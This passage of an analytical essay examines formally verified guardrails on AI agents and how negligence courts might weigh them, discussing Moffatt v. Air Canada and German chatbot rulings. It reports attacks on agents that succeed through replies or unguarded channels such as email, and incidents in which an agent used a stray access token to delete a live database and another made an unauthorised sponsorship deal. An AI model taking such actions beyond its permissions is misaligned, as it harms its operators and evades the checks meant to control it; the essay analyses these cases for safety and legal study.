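| Software connecting the verified code to the outside world | 11 |
| Tools used to check the proofs | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

One verified system relied on each customer request arriving in one piece, and the server crashed when a request arrived in parts. Another relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. Both proofs depended on an assumption about the outside world that the connecting software didn't make true. An airline's guardrail could fail in the same way if its adapter read a fare in the wrong currency or used the previous night's copy of the bookings.

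The zero in the table matters as much as the 11. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, although they looked specifically for them in a study that took more than eight months, and mature systems without proofs have many. The proofs had evidently removed a difficult class of error. The remaining bugs were mostly in components of a few hundred lines that ordinary testing could reach, and the researchers' testing tools detected 13 of the 16. The three systems were research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold for commercial products, but a company can still use the study to decide where to test.

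Proof tools also have faults. In April 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a fault in its proof checker that let deliberately crafted code pass off a false theorem as proved. A developer would be unlikely to trigger the July fault by accident, but a supplier with something to gain could exploit it, so a buyer can reasonably ask which version of Lean checked the proof.

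### A channel that nobody connected

In the email case, the guardrail controls the booking system, but the agent gets the same result by emailing the refunds team, so the guardrail never receives a cancellation request. The employee who added the email tool could have noticed the gap, and so could the clerk who received the unusual request.

A company first has to know which of its tools can cause harm. *PolicyGuard* describes a system in which a language model sorts the tools into those that change something and those that only read, and the verifier checks only calls to the first group. If the model put a tool that changes something in the read-only group, the verifier would not check calls to that tool. Even a correct list goes out of date when someone adds a tool or gives the agent a new password.

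We can learn little from benchmarks about how often companies miss a channel. Sankar and colleagues knew all 43 agent tools in their τ²-bench tests in advance and wrote the specification to cover them. A real airline may have old administrative accounts, partner websites and scripts that no single employee could list. A company can look for missed channels by comparing the booking system's record of changes with the guardrail's log. Any change made under the agent's account without a matching log entry must have gone around the guardrail. This comparison wouldn't catch the email case, though, because a clerk made that change.

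General-purpose tools create a related problem. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls in the DTap tests because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were operating-system commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. Stopping them was the safe decision, but a company that needs such a tool has an incentive to exempt it from the guardrail, which would leave the tool's calls unchecked.

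### Harmful words

The agent makes no tool call when it gives the passenger false advice about missing her flight. Sankar and colleagues tested customer-service and travel agents against attacks of this kind, in which the harm lay entirely in the reply. The attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without LeanGuard and in 30.2% with it. With LeanGuard, the success rate varied from 14.8% for the smallest model to 48.3% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

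Even the fall from 41.0% to 30.2% may overstate the protection. LeanGuard doesn't check replies, though blocking a call can change how a conversation continues. The researchers also could not score some episodes, more of them with the guardrail than without it.

The boundary is clearer in medical tasks. Under direct attack, the success rate fell to zero for the three kinds of attack that needed a tool call, but stayed between 21.4% and 37.0% for the five that could succeed through the reply alone. Of the 289 attacks across DTap that still succeeded with LeanGuard in place, 158 involved no permitted tool calls.

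The passenger who stays at home asked the agent because she didn't know the rule, so she is unlikely to notice the mistake. An employee who reads a sample of conversations might catch it, as might a separate check on the agent's messages, such as the Amazon service described earlier.

### Does a partial guarantee make people less careful?

A guardrail that covers part of the risk could still leave customers worse off if it led the airline to drop other checks. The danger is false assurance, or more confidence in a system than its guarantee supports. At the airline, it could affect the reviewer who approves model-written rules, the employee who reads conversations, or the manager who decides whether anyone should still read them.

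Psychologists have studied a similar problem called automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, instead of other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them to events and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the gauges showed otherwise and they had learned in training that the gauges were reliable.

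Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

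A better aid may even encourage less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters, some with help from AI, assess job applications. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality one, apparently because they put in less work.

These experiments concern people who receive advice about individual cases. A guardrail decides on its own, usually with no employee watching each call, so the percentages don't carry over to guardrails. The closest match is a reviewer reading a specification drafted by a model, who sees a plausible answer before forming her own, much as the radiologists did. The EU AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight. None of the three experiments tested whether the words "formally verified" make the effect stronger.

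Nobody appears to have measured whether firms read fewer conversations or employ fewer reviewers after they install a verified guardrail. Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent controls, report a different reaction from their field testing, but give no figures. Rules that are too strict make agents less useful, and developers then switch the protection off altogether. The claim that guarantees lead firms to cut other checks is plausible but unproven, so a court would need evidence about the particular company, such as whether it stopped its audits when it installed the guardrail.

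### When a claim goes further than the evidence

Overstatement can also be unlawful in itself. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a proposed order against Workado. Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, and Workado had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. The order required Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims about the tool's effectiveness.

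In an earlier case, announced in September 2024, the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false and misleading statements about their use of AI. They settled for penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said its voice system removed the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed human help.

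None of these cases involved a mathematical proof, and several concerned claims with little evidence. A verified guardrail does provide evidence, but for a narrower claim than marketers might want to make. An airline using LeanGuard could truthfully advertise that its software blocks every tool call the specification forbids. To advertise an agent proven to follow its refund policy, the airline would also need evidence that the specification matched the policy and that the agent described the policy correctly to customers. Overstating what was proven in an insurance application could lead to a separate dispute with the insurer.

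### What a statement of scope must contain

Defenders of these systems can reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, as long as everyone knows what it covers. Sankar and colleagues' tests give them some support. The share of conversations that a judge flagged for violating any part of the written policy, including parts that LeanGuard doesn't formalise, fell from 9.7% to 6.5% (p = 0.002). The judge is imperfect, but the result suggests that the benefit extends beyond the guardrail's own definition of a violation.

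The proviso matters, however, because accurate figures can mislead when their scope is missing. The hand-coded medical rules that Mondl and colleagues compared with their own achieved an unsafe rate of 0%, but only against the 23 requirements they covered out of 88. Similarly, every direct attack on DTap's travel agents failed with LeanGuard in place, but so did every legitimate task. To let a customer, insurer or court judge such a figure, a statement of scope would need at least the following:

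- the property that the proof establishes, in plain words, with the versions of the guardrail, the specification and the proof checker
- the clauses of the written policy that the specification covers and those it leaves out, with the name of whoever compared the two and the method they used
- the records and confirmations that the guardrail trusts, and who is responsible for keeping them accurate
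- every tool and account available to the agent, marked to show which ones the guardrail controls
- what checks the agent's messages, or a plain admission that nothing does
- test results with their conditions, including how much legitimate work the guardrail blocked
- the date of the last review and the changes that require a new one, such as a revised policy or an added tool

For the airline, a short version might read: "The guardrail blocks cancellation and refund requests that break any of the 14 rules listed below. It relies on our booking records and on confirmations from the customer's screen. It does not control email or check what the agent tells customers. In October, two employees compared the rules with our refund policy." A judge or a claims manager could check each sentence against documents.

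Publishing the statement won't be enough if nobody acts on it. The students in the flight experiment knew their gauges were reliable but often followed the computer anyway. The airline would do better to attach a task to each gap and name an employee to read a weekly sample of conversations, compare the logs, and check the specification whenever the policy changes. If an agent later causes harm through one of those gaps, the records of that work will show whether the company looked for the problem its statement had identified.

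## Would a verified guardrail have changed the Air Canada chatbot case?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had relied on false refund advice from its website's chatbot. A guardrail on tool calls doesn't check for that kind of harm. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had a verified guardrail, but the facts are simple enough to work out what would have happened with one.

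### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the discount if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but the policy on that page ruled out discounts requested after travel was complete.

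Moffatt bought a one-way ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38, then applied for the discount on 17 November. The two sides were still exchanging emails in February 2023, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

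Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a type of negligence in which the careless act is a statement. Unlike many negligence claims, it can cover purely financial loss. Rivers took the five elements of negligent misrepresentation from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Queen v. Cognos* and found in Moffatt's favour.

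| What Moffatt had to prove | Why the claim succeeded |
|---|---|
| The airline owed a duty of care | It was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted it, and a representative had admitted as much |
| The airline made it negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
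| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

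He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost with the discount. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The individual amounts in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88, because two of the additions are out by C$10.)

### How little the tribunal knew

The finding on care is one short paragraph. Rivers stated that the airline had not taken reasonable care. He answered the airline's point about the link by saying that it had not explained why the webpage was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. That is a good answer to the suggestion that Moffatt should have known better, but it doesn't identify anything the airline did wrong when it built, tested or monitored the chatbot.

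Rivers had little evidence and decided the case on documents, without an oral hearing. An employee represented Air Canada. Rivers recorded that the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he mentions no test results, logs or account of who kept its answers up to date. The chatbot may not have been a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee could have written the reply in advance.

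Moffatt had the burden of proving that Air Canada was careless, and Rivers probably inferred this from the contradiction between the airline's webpage and its chatbot. An airline with the right rule on one page and the wrong rule in its chatbot has apparently not compared the two, so the inference is fair if the airline offers no other explanation. Rivers explicitly drew a similar inference on a different issue. When the airline filed no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, he assumed that the evidence would not have helped it.

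The decision therefore supports the modest claim that a company may lose if its chatbot misinforms a customer and the company offers no evidence of care. The tribunal never weighed a safeguard, so its reasons do not show how it would have treated one.

### Replaying the dispute

Suppose the chatbot had been an agent that could pay refunds, and Air Canada had put a guardrail like LeanGuard between it and the payment system. The formal specification contains the rule the airline applied to Moffatt, which allowed no retroactive claims. On 11 November the agent gives the same false advice. It makes no tool call, so the guardrail has nothing to check. On 17 November Moffatt sends in the form, and the agent proposes a partial refund, consistent with its earlier advice. The guardrail checks the airline's records, which show that Moffatt has already paid the full fare and flown out, and blocks the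 payment.

If a verified guardrail had enforced the airline's refund policy, Moffatt would have received the same refusal that led to the dispute. An agent without a guardrail might have paid the refund in breach of that policy, and Moffatt would have had no reason to complain.

Writing the specification might also have helped by making the airline decide what its rule meant. Moffatt applied the day before the flight home. Rivers reports that the rule excluded requests made after travel was complete. If each ticket counted as separate travel, the airline could have refused the discount on the first ticket and owed it on the second. If "travel" meant the whole trip, it could have owed the discount on both. Both claims fail only if "retroactive" means after purchase. Rivers didn't need to choose between these readings, but an employee turning the page into exact rules would almost certainly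 have had to.

A checker on the chatbot's draft answers, like the Amazon service discussed earlier, would have had a better chance of preventing the loss. The chatbot's advice implied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim, but the fare rule excluded that passenger, so the checker's correct result would have been "invalid".

The checker could still have failed. If the chatbot's error came from an outdated document, and the airline had encoded the 90-day rule from that same document, the checker would have approved the false advice. The chatbot's wording was also awkward to translate because it only implied that people could claim after a flight, by telling those who had "already travelled" to "kindly" send in a form within 90 days. A language model might have translated this as a statement about the deadline and missed the part about eligibility.

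| What Air Canada has in place | What happens to the false advice | Its argument that it took care |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on refunds only | Moffatt reads it | Beside the point, because nothing checked the advice |
| Text checker with the wrong fare rule | The checker approves it and Moffatt reads it | Weak, because anyone who compared the rule with the airline's own page would have found the error |
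| Text checker with the right rule, but no software that acts on the result | The checker flags it and Moffatt reads it anyway | Very weak, because the airline's own log contained a warning |
| Text checker with the right rule, and software that withholds failed answers | Moffatt reads it only if the checker misreads it | Potentially strong, depending on testing and earlier complaints |

### Should the airline then have won?

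Rivers described the standard as reasonable care to ensure that the company's representations are accurate and not misleading. A proof about refunds doesn't show that the airline met that standard, and it might have hurt the airline's case. Moffatt could have pointed out that the airline had an exact, machine-readable version of its fare rule and used it to stop improper payments, but not to check what it told customers.

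The last row of the table is the difficult one. Suppose the airline had encoded the rule correctly, an employee had compared it with the webpage, and tests had included questions about late claims. Suppose also that no customer had complained about similar advice, and that the checker let this one answer through because the wording was unusual. The airline could then have shown the tribunal the encoded rule, the employee's notes, the test results and the log entry for 11 November. On that evidence it should have won in negligence, because a company can take reasonable care to prevent a mistake and still make it once.

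A serious counterargument is that the airline could have given everyone who asked about bereavement fares the same paragraph, written and approved by an employee. The fare rule was short and the question was predictable, especially from people who had just lost a relative and needed to fly at once. If a fixed answer would have been cheaper and more reliable, an elaborate checker on freely written answers looks like the wrong precaution, however well the airline had tested it. The airline would have needed a good reason to let the chatbot write its own answers to this question.

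Rivers also might not have accepted evidence of care, since he said the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. But if that responsibility were automatic, he would not have needed to go on to make a finding on reasonable care. His statement about the website is better read as attributing the chatbot's words to the airline, which left him to decide whether the airline had been careless in giving them. If the airline had shown that it took reasonable care, a blameless customer would have lost about C$650, which is a reason to ask whether contract or consumer law should compensate him anyway.

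### What others have made of the decision

*Moffatt* attracted far more attention than its legal weight would suggest. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a lawyers' commentary from the following week, compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court and notes that the story had already made international news. Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental development because earlier law had dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

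Lawyers elsewhere use the Air Canada case mainly as a guide to what their own courts might do. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, call it instructive for South Africa, where no reported case had yet addressed corporate liability for chatbots. They expect the company that deployed the chatbot to be liable.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) pairs *Moffatt* with a German judgment and suggests that courts may "effectively" be holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. That overstates the reasoning in *Moffatt*, which rests on a failure to take care, though the result may be the same for a company that offers no evidence. The firm had found no similar American decision as of June 2026. It also cites AB 316, a 2025 California law that bars defendants from arguing that their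 AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, so the law doesn't exclude evidence about a guardrail.

### A filter that came too late

The German judgment involved a real text filter. Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 someone asked it whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and, in reply to further questions, gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent the company a formal warning and then sued for an injunction.

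Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the warning. Before restoring it, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that removed the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist) from the chatbot's answers. A programmer could easily prove that such a filter never lets the word through. But the filter would also block true statements about any colleagues who did hold the title, and it could miss false claims that used other words.

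In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted the injunction. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material from the website, and that the company could not have foreseen the false answers. The court held that the answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct. The company's duty-of-care argument didn't apply because that duty concerns companies that enable a third party's violation, and a chatbot is not a third party.

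The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if liability had depended on care. Prospective patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the filter that the company quickly installed to fix the problem showed that it could have prevented the false answers before launch. Air Canada might have faced the same difficulty, since its representative spoke of updating the chatbot only after Moffatt had complained. If a good text checker is cheap and easy to install, companies without one will find it harder to argue that they took care.

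### Google's AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), an interim judgment of 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26), Munich's regional court applied similar reasoning to a search engine. Two related publishing companies objected to Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that accompany its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for one publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam". In January 2026, that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. The overview linked the publishers to unrelated companies, and its first source was a law firm's article about somebody else.

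Google relied on decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that require a search engine to act on other people's pages only after it is notified of an obvious violation. The Munich court found that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they contained summaries and judgements of the material in new words, as well as claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google was therefore a direct interferer, meaning someone whose own conduct causes the harm, and is liable under German law regardless of fault. The court prohibited most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had not asked for damages in these proceedings.

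The court discussed care repeatedly, though care didn't decide whether the publishers got their injunction. The court thought that Google could have checked the overviews, at least by automatically comparing them with the pages they drew on. It left open whether a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not made the comparison. Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. It couldn't, and it had not shown that any person or system had checked them.

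A text checker that compared each sentence with the linked pages might have removed the invented connection to other companies. Passing that check would not have met the burden of proof on the remaining claims. Some of those may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that reviews by unknown users don't prove a claim true. An overview can match its sources and still be false, just as a guardrail can apply its rules correctly to a wrong booking record.

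Finally, Google argued that its system no longer produced the offending text. The court replied that Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty, and that nobody could be sure the text would not return. The Hamm judgment suggests that a formal proof that certain statements can't recur would not have been enough, even though it might have addressed the second reason. That court recorded that Aesthetify's chatbot could no longer make the false claims, but still found a risk of repetition because the company had not signed an undertaking.

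A verified filter could matter more after an injunction. The Hamm order threatens fines only for culpable breaches, so the company would have an argument against a fine if a prohibited statement got past a well-tested filter for a reason the company could not have anticipated.

Both German cases may still be unsettled. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm judgment as not final and says an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice is permitted. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google said in June 2026 it planned to appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* lists the Munich injunction as in force.

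Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these rulings, along with a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt decision on AI Overviews, as part of a convergence across different areas of German law. The Frankfurt court accepted only in principle that Google could be liable. PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

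### Two companies that won on care

Evidence of care helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in the US state of Georgia, where a court dismissed the case in May 2025. The claimant, a man named Walters, sued after ChatGPT generated false statements about him. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge as saying that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up, but the judge answered that this would amount to strict liability. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* also quotes a finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care by working to reduce such errors and repeatedly warning users.

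The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a similar result around the turn of 2026. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked an AI application about a university, and it invented a campus. According to Sixth Tone, when Liang proved it wrong, the application offered compensation and suggested that he sue, which he did. The court held that the system had no legal status of its own, so its promise didn't bind the provider. In *Moffatt*, the same premise, that a chatbot is not a legal person, had counted against the company. The Hangzhou court also found that the provider had met its duty of care. Song and Wang mention as grounds that the provider had used accuracy measures common in the industry and had reminded users that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed, and Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

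An airline could cite both cases to argue that a false answer doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but its position is weaker than OpenAI's or the Chinese provider's. Those companies ran general-purpose systems that might be asked about anyone or anything. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about Air Canada's own fares. The airline had the correct rule, and customers had good reason to trust it. Warnings would probably help the airline less too, since Rivers found against Air Canada even though the reply that misled Moffatt linked to the right answer. The airline would have to rely mainly on the quality of its checks. None of the defendants in these cases appears to have offered a formal proof as evidence of that quality.

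## How would a court decide whether a verified guardrail was reasonable care?

No court appears to have ruled on a verified guardrail, so a judge would have to use the general tests of carelessness that courts developed in cases about barges, tugs and railways. The judge would weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and would also consider what others in the trade do, what regulations require and what the company could have foreseen. A claimant who proves carelessness must then show that it caused the harm.

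### The Learned Hand test

The best-known American formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines while moving other barges, and soon afterwards six barges broke loose. The Anna C drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

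The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the court had to decide whether leaving her unattended was careless, which would reduce the amount. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour where wartime traffic kept barges constantly moving. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The owner bore none of the loss from the collision, because the men on the tug would have ignored the bargee's protests.

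The owner could not excuse the bargee's absence merely by showing that the barge was properly tied up. Similarly, an airline with a sound, verified guardrail may still need an employee who notices when something else goes wrong.

### The test with figures

Suppose an airline's agent handles 100,000 refund conversations a year. All the figures in this example are illustrative, though two of them follow LeanGuard's test results. Without a guardrail, the agent takes a forbidden action in 2% of conversations, roughly the rate among unguarded agents in those tests, and each one costs a customer $150. The expected loss for the year is:

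100,000 × 0.02 × $150 = $300,000

Building and maintaining the guardrail costs $120,000 a year. Employees also have to finish tasks the agent no longer completes. In LeanGuard's tests, task success fell by 1.8 percentage points, which here means 1,800 conversations at $10 each, or $18,000. The total burden of $138,000 is less than $300,000, so an airline that ran this agent without a guardrail would be negligent.

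The airline's lawyers could challenge the 2% figure because it comes from small models. If a newer model took forbidden actions in fewer than 0.92% of conversations, the guardrail would cost more than the harm it prevented. They could also argue that many forbidden actions hurt no customer. An agent that skips the identity check and then refunds the right person breaks a rule but harms no customer, and the airline itself bears the loss from a refund it didn't owe. If fewer than 46% of the 2,000 forbidden actions cost a customer $150, the airline would win on this test. The claimant's lawyers could reply that deleting a single request for medical oxygen might cause more harm than a year of mistaken refunds.

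A court would also ask which precaution the airline left out. Suppose an ordinary rule-checker, without a proof, costs $98,000 including staff time and stops 1,900 of the 2,000 forbidden actions. Adding the proof costs another $40,000 and stops the remaining 100, which would have caused $15,000 in losses. The airline would be negligent if it omitted the checker, but not if it omitted only the proof.

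Suppose the agent also gives false refund advice in 1% of conversations, and each instance again costs $150, for a total of $150,000. A guardrail on tool calls prevents none of this loss. Having employees write answers in advance would cost $10,000 and might prevent half of it.

| Precaution | Burden (B) | Loss prevented (P × L) | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-checker without a proof | $98,000 | $285,000 | Yes |
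| Proof added to that checker | $40,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Verified guardrail, as a protection against false advice | $138,000 | $0 | No |
| Staff-written answers to common refund questions | $10,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
| Comparing the specification with the written policy | $1,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

The last row applies to an airline that already has the guardrail. If the specification contained the baggage mistake described earlier, the agent might overcharge 600 gold members $50 each in a year, a loss of $30,000. Even if the chance of that mistake were one in five, the expected loss would be $6,000, far more than the cost of having two employees compare the rules with the baggage table. So even after an airline buys a guardrail, the court can apply the same test to the next precaution.

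The result in the second row could change quickly. Sankar and colleagues' proof covers every policy written in their rule language, so a second company that adopts the same checker doesn't have to repeat the proof. If the proof came free with the software, a $15,000 benefit would more than justify it. Even at full price, the proof would pass the test if each mistake cost $5,000 instead of $150.

Courts rarely have figures this neat, and they don't need them. Canada's Supreme Court uses the same three considerations without the algebra. Alexi's *What is the standard of care required by the courts* quotes the passage where the Court lists the likelihood of a foreseeable harm, its gravity and the cost of preventing it. A court may also look at outside indicators of reasonable conduct, such as custom.

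### What other companies do

Industry custom is attractive evidence because it spares a judge from working out the costs and benefits. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But a company that follows custom can still lose its case.

The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck, and each lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug carried a radio that could receive weather reports. With one, the crews would have had warning in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, which they had passed the night before. The trial judge held that the lack of radios made the tugs unseaworthy, and the appeals court agreed.

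Only one towing line had supplied its tugs with radios. In a passage Whitney reproduces for students in *Economics 319*, Hand conceded that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he said courts must have the last word because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He noted that an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable if the crew maintained it. He added that the tug owner had no custom to rely on, since some tugs had radios and others did not.

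Verified guardrails are at a similar or earlier stage. Several designs date from 2026, and nothing suggests that airlines or retailers commonly use them. Simpler controls are better established. *Acting with AI* describes how the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, can require approval before running commands or using the network. A company that gave an agent access to payments with no permission controls would therefore have trouble arguing that such controls were not yet common in the industry.

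A defendant can still point to the lack of settled standards. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects companies to argue that they followed prevailing practice and that claimants are judging them with hindsight. That argument is fairly strong now for a verified guardrail. LeanGuard appeared only in November 2026, so an airline could not have installed it before an accident that spring. Its reliability is also less clear than that of the radios was. LeanGuard blocked little of the agents' ordinary work in one set of tests and most of it in another, depending on how the researchers had set the permissions.

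### Complying with regulations and standards

A company might have more protection if it had installed a guardrail that a regulation or published standard called for. Under section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, complying with a relevant statute is evidence that a company was not negligent, but a court may still find that it should have done more.

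The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ryan v. Victoria (City)* (1999) shows that a company can be held liable even if it complied with every applicable safety standard. Murray Ryan was riding a motorcycle across railway tracks that ran along a city street when his front wheel caught in the gap beside the rail. Regulations allowed a gap as narrow as 2.5 inches. The railways had widened it to four inches in 1982, which also met the standards. But they knew or should have known of three similar accidents between 1982 and 1986, and they could have narrowed the gap or fitted fillers.

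An appeal court had cleared the railways over the width because they had complied with their statutory duties. The Supreme Court restored the finding of negligence and abandoned an old rule that had given railways special protection. It held that statutory and common-law duties exist side by side, but that complying with the statute may satisfy both in appropriate circumstances.

An airline that relies on a specification it wrote itself starts from a weaker position than the railways did, and its response to complaints would matter at least as much. If three passengers had reported cancellations caused by misfiled bookings, the airline would know about a hazard that the guardrail can't detect. Messaging each traveller before cancelling their booking might be the equivalent of the flange filler.

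### What the company could foresee

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and almost any accident can sound foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how a lawyer describes it. Abungu (2026) expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular error, which may have been almost impossible to predict because the AI system's decision process is obscure. In the case of the two passengers with the same surname, the man's lawyer would say that agents sometimes act on the wrong customer's record, while the airline's lawyer would say that nobody could have predicted this confusion in this conversation.

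A court is more likely to adopt the general description of the risk. As Och explains, courts often ask whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. But the outcome isn't certain. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that courts may find an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

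Incidents made public in 2026 help claimants, and *Acting with AI* recounts two. One agent, asked to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs while its user slept. Another published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

A third incident bears more directly on guardrails. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in late April when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. *AI and the Law Series overview*, from the law firm Wilk Auslander, explains that the company recovered its data from the provider's backups. It also quotes the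 founder's description of what happened as "not only possible but inevitable", a remark that a customer suing over lost bookings would quote too.

A guardrail connected only to the agent's official tools might never have received that deletion request. After April 2026, a company that leaves powerful credentials where an agent can read them will find it hard to argue that their use was unforeseeable. A company whose agent did the same thing in January has a better argument, because courts judge care by what people could reasonably have known at the time. The incidents show only that P is above zero, so the claimant still needs evidence of how large it is.

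### When the guardrail worked but the rule was missing

Suppose the airline's written policy forbids the agent to remove a medical request unless the passenger asks it to, but the specification has no rule about this. While changing a seat, the agent deletes a passenger's request for oxygen. The guardrail allows the call because it breaks no rule in the specification, and the passenger falls ill on board. He can't blame the lack of a guardrail, so to pass the "but for" test he has to identify something else careless that the airline did or failed to do.

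The most obvious argument for negligence is that the defendant failed to compare the specification with the policy. The plaintiff must show that a careful comparison would have revealed the missing rule, and that the rule would have prevented the harm.

The guardrail makes the second point unusually easy to test. Its decision depends only on the rules and the recorded facts, so an expert can add the missing rule, rerun the logged call and see whether the guardrail denies it. An expert can't rerun a language model with the same confidence, because its output may vary and, as Och notes, updates and retraining can make it hard to establish which version caused an injury. The airline could still argue that, after a denial, the agent would have reached the same result in another way.

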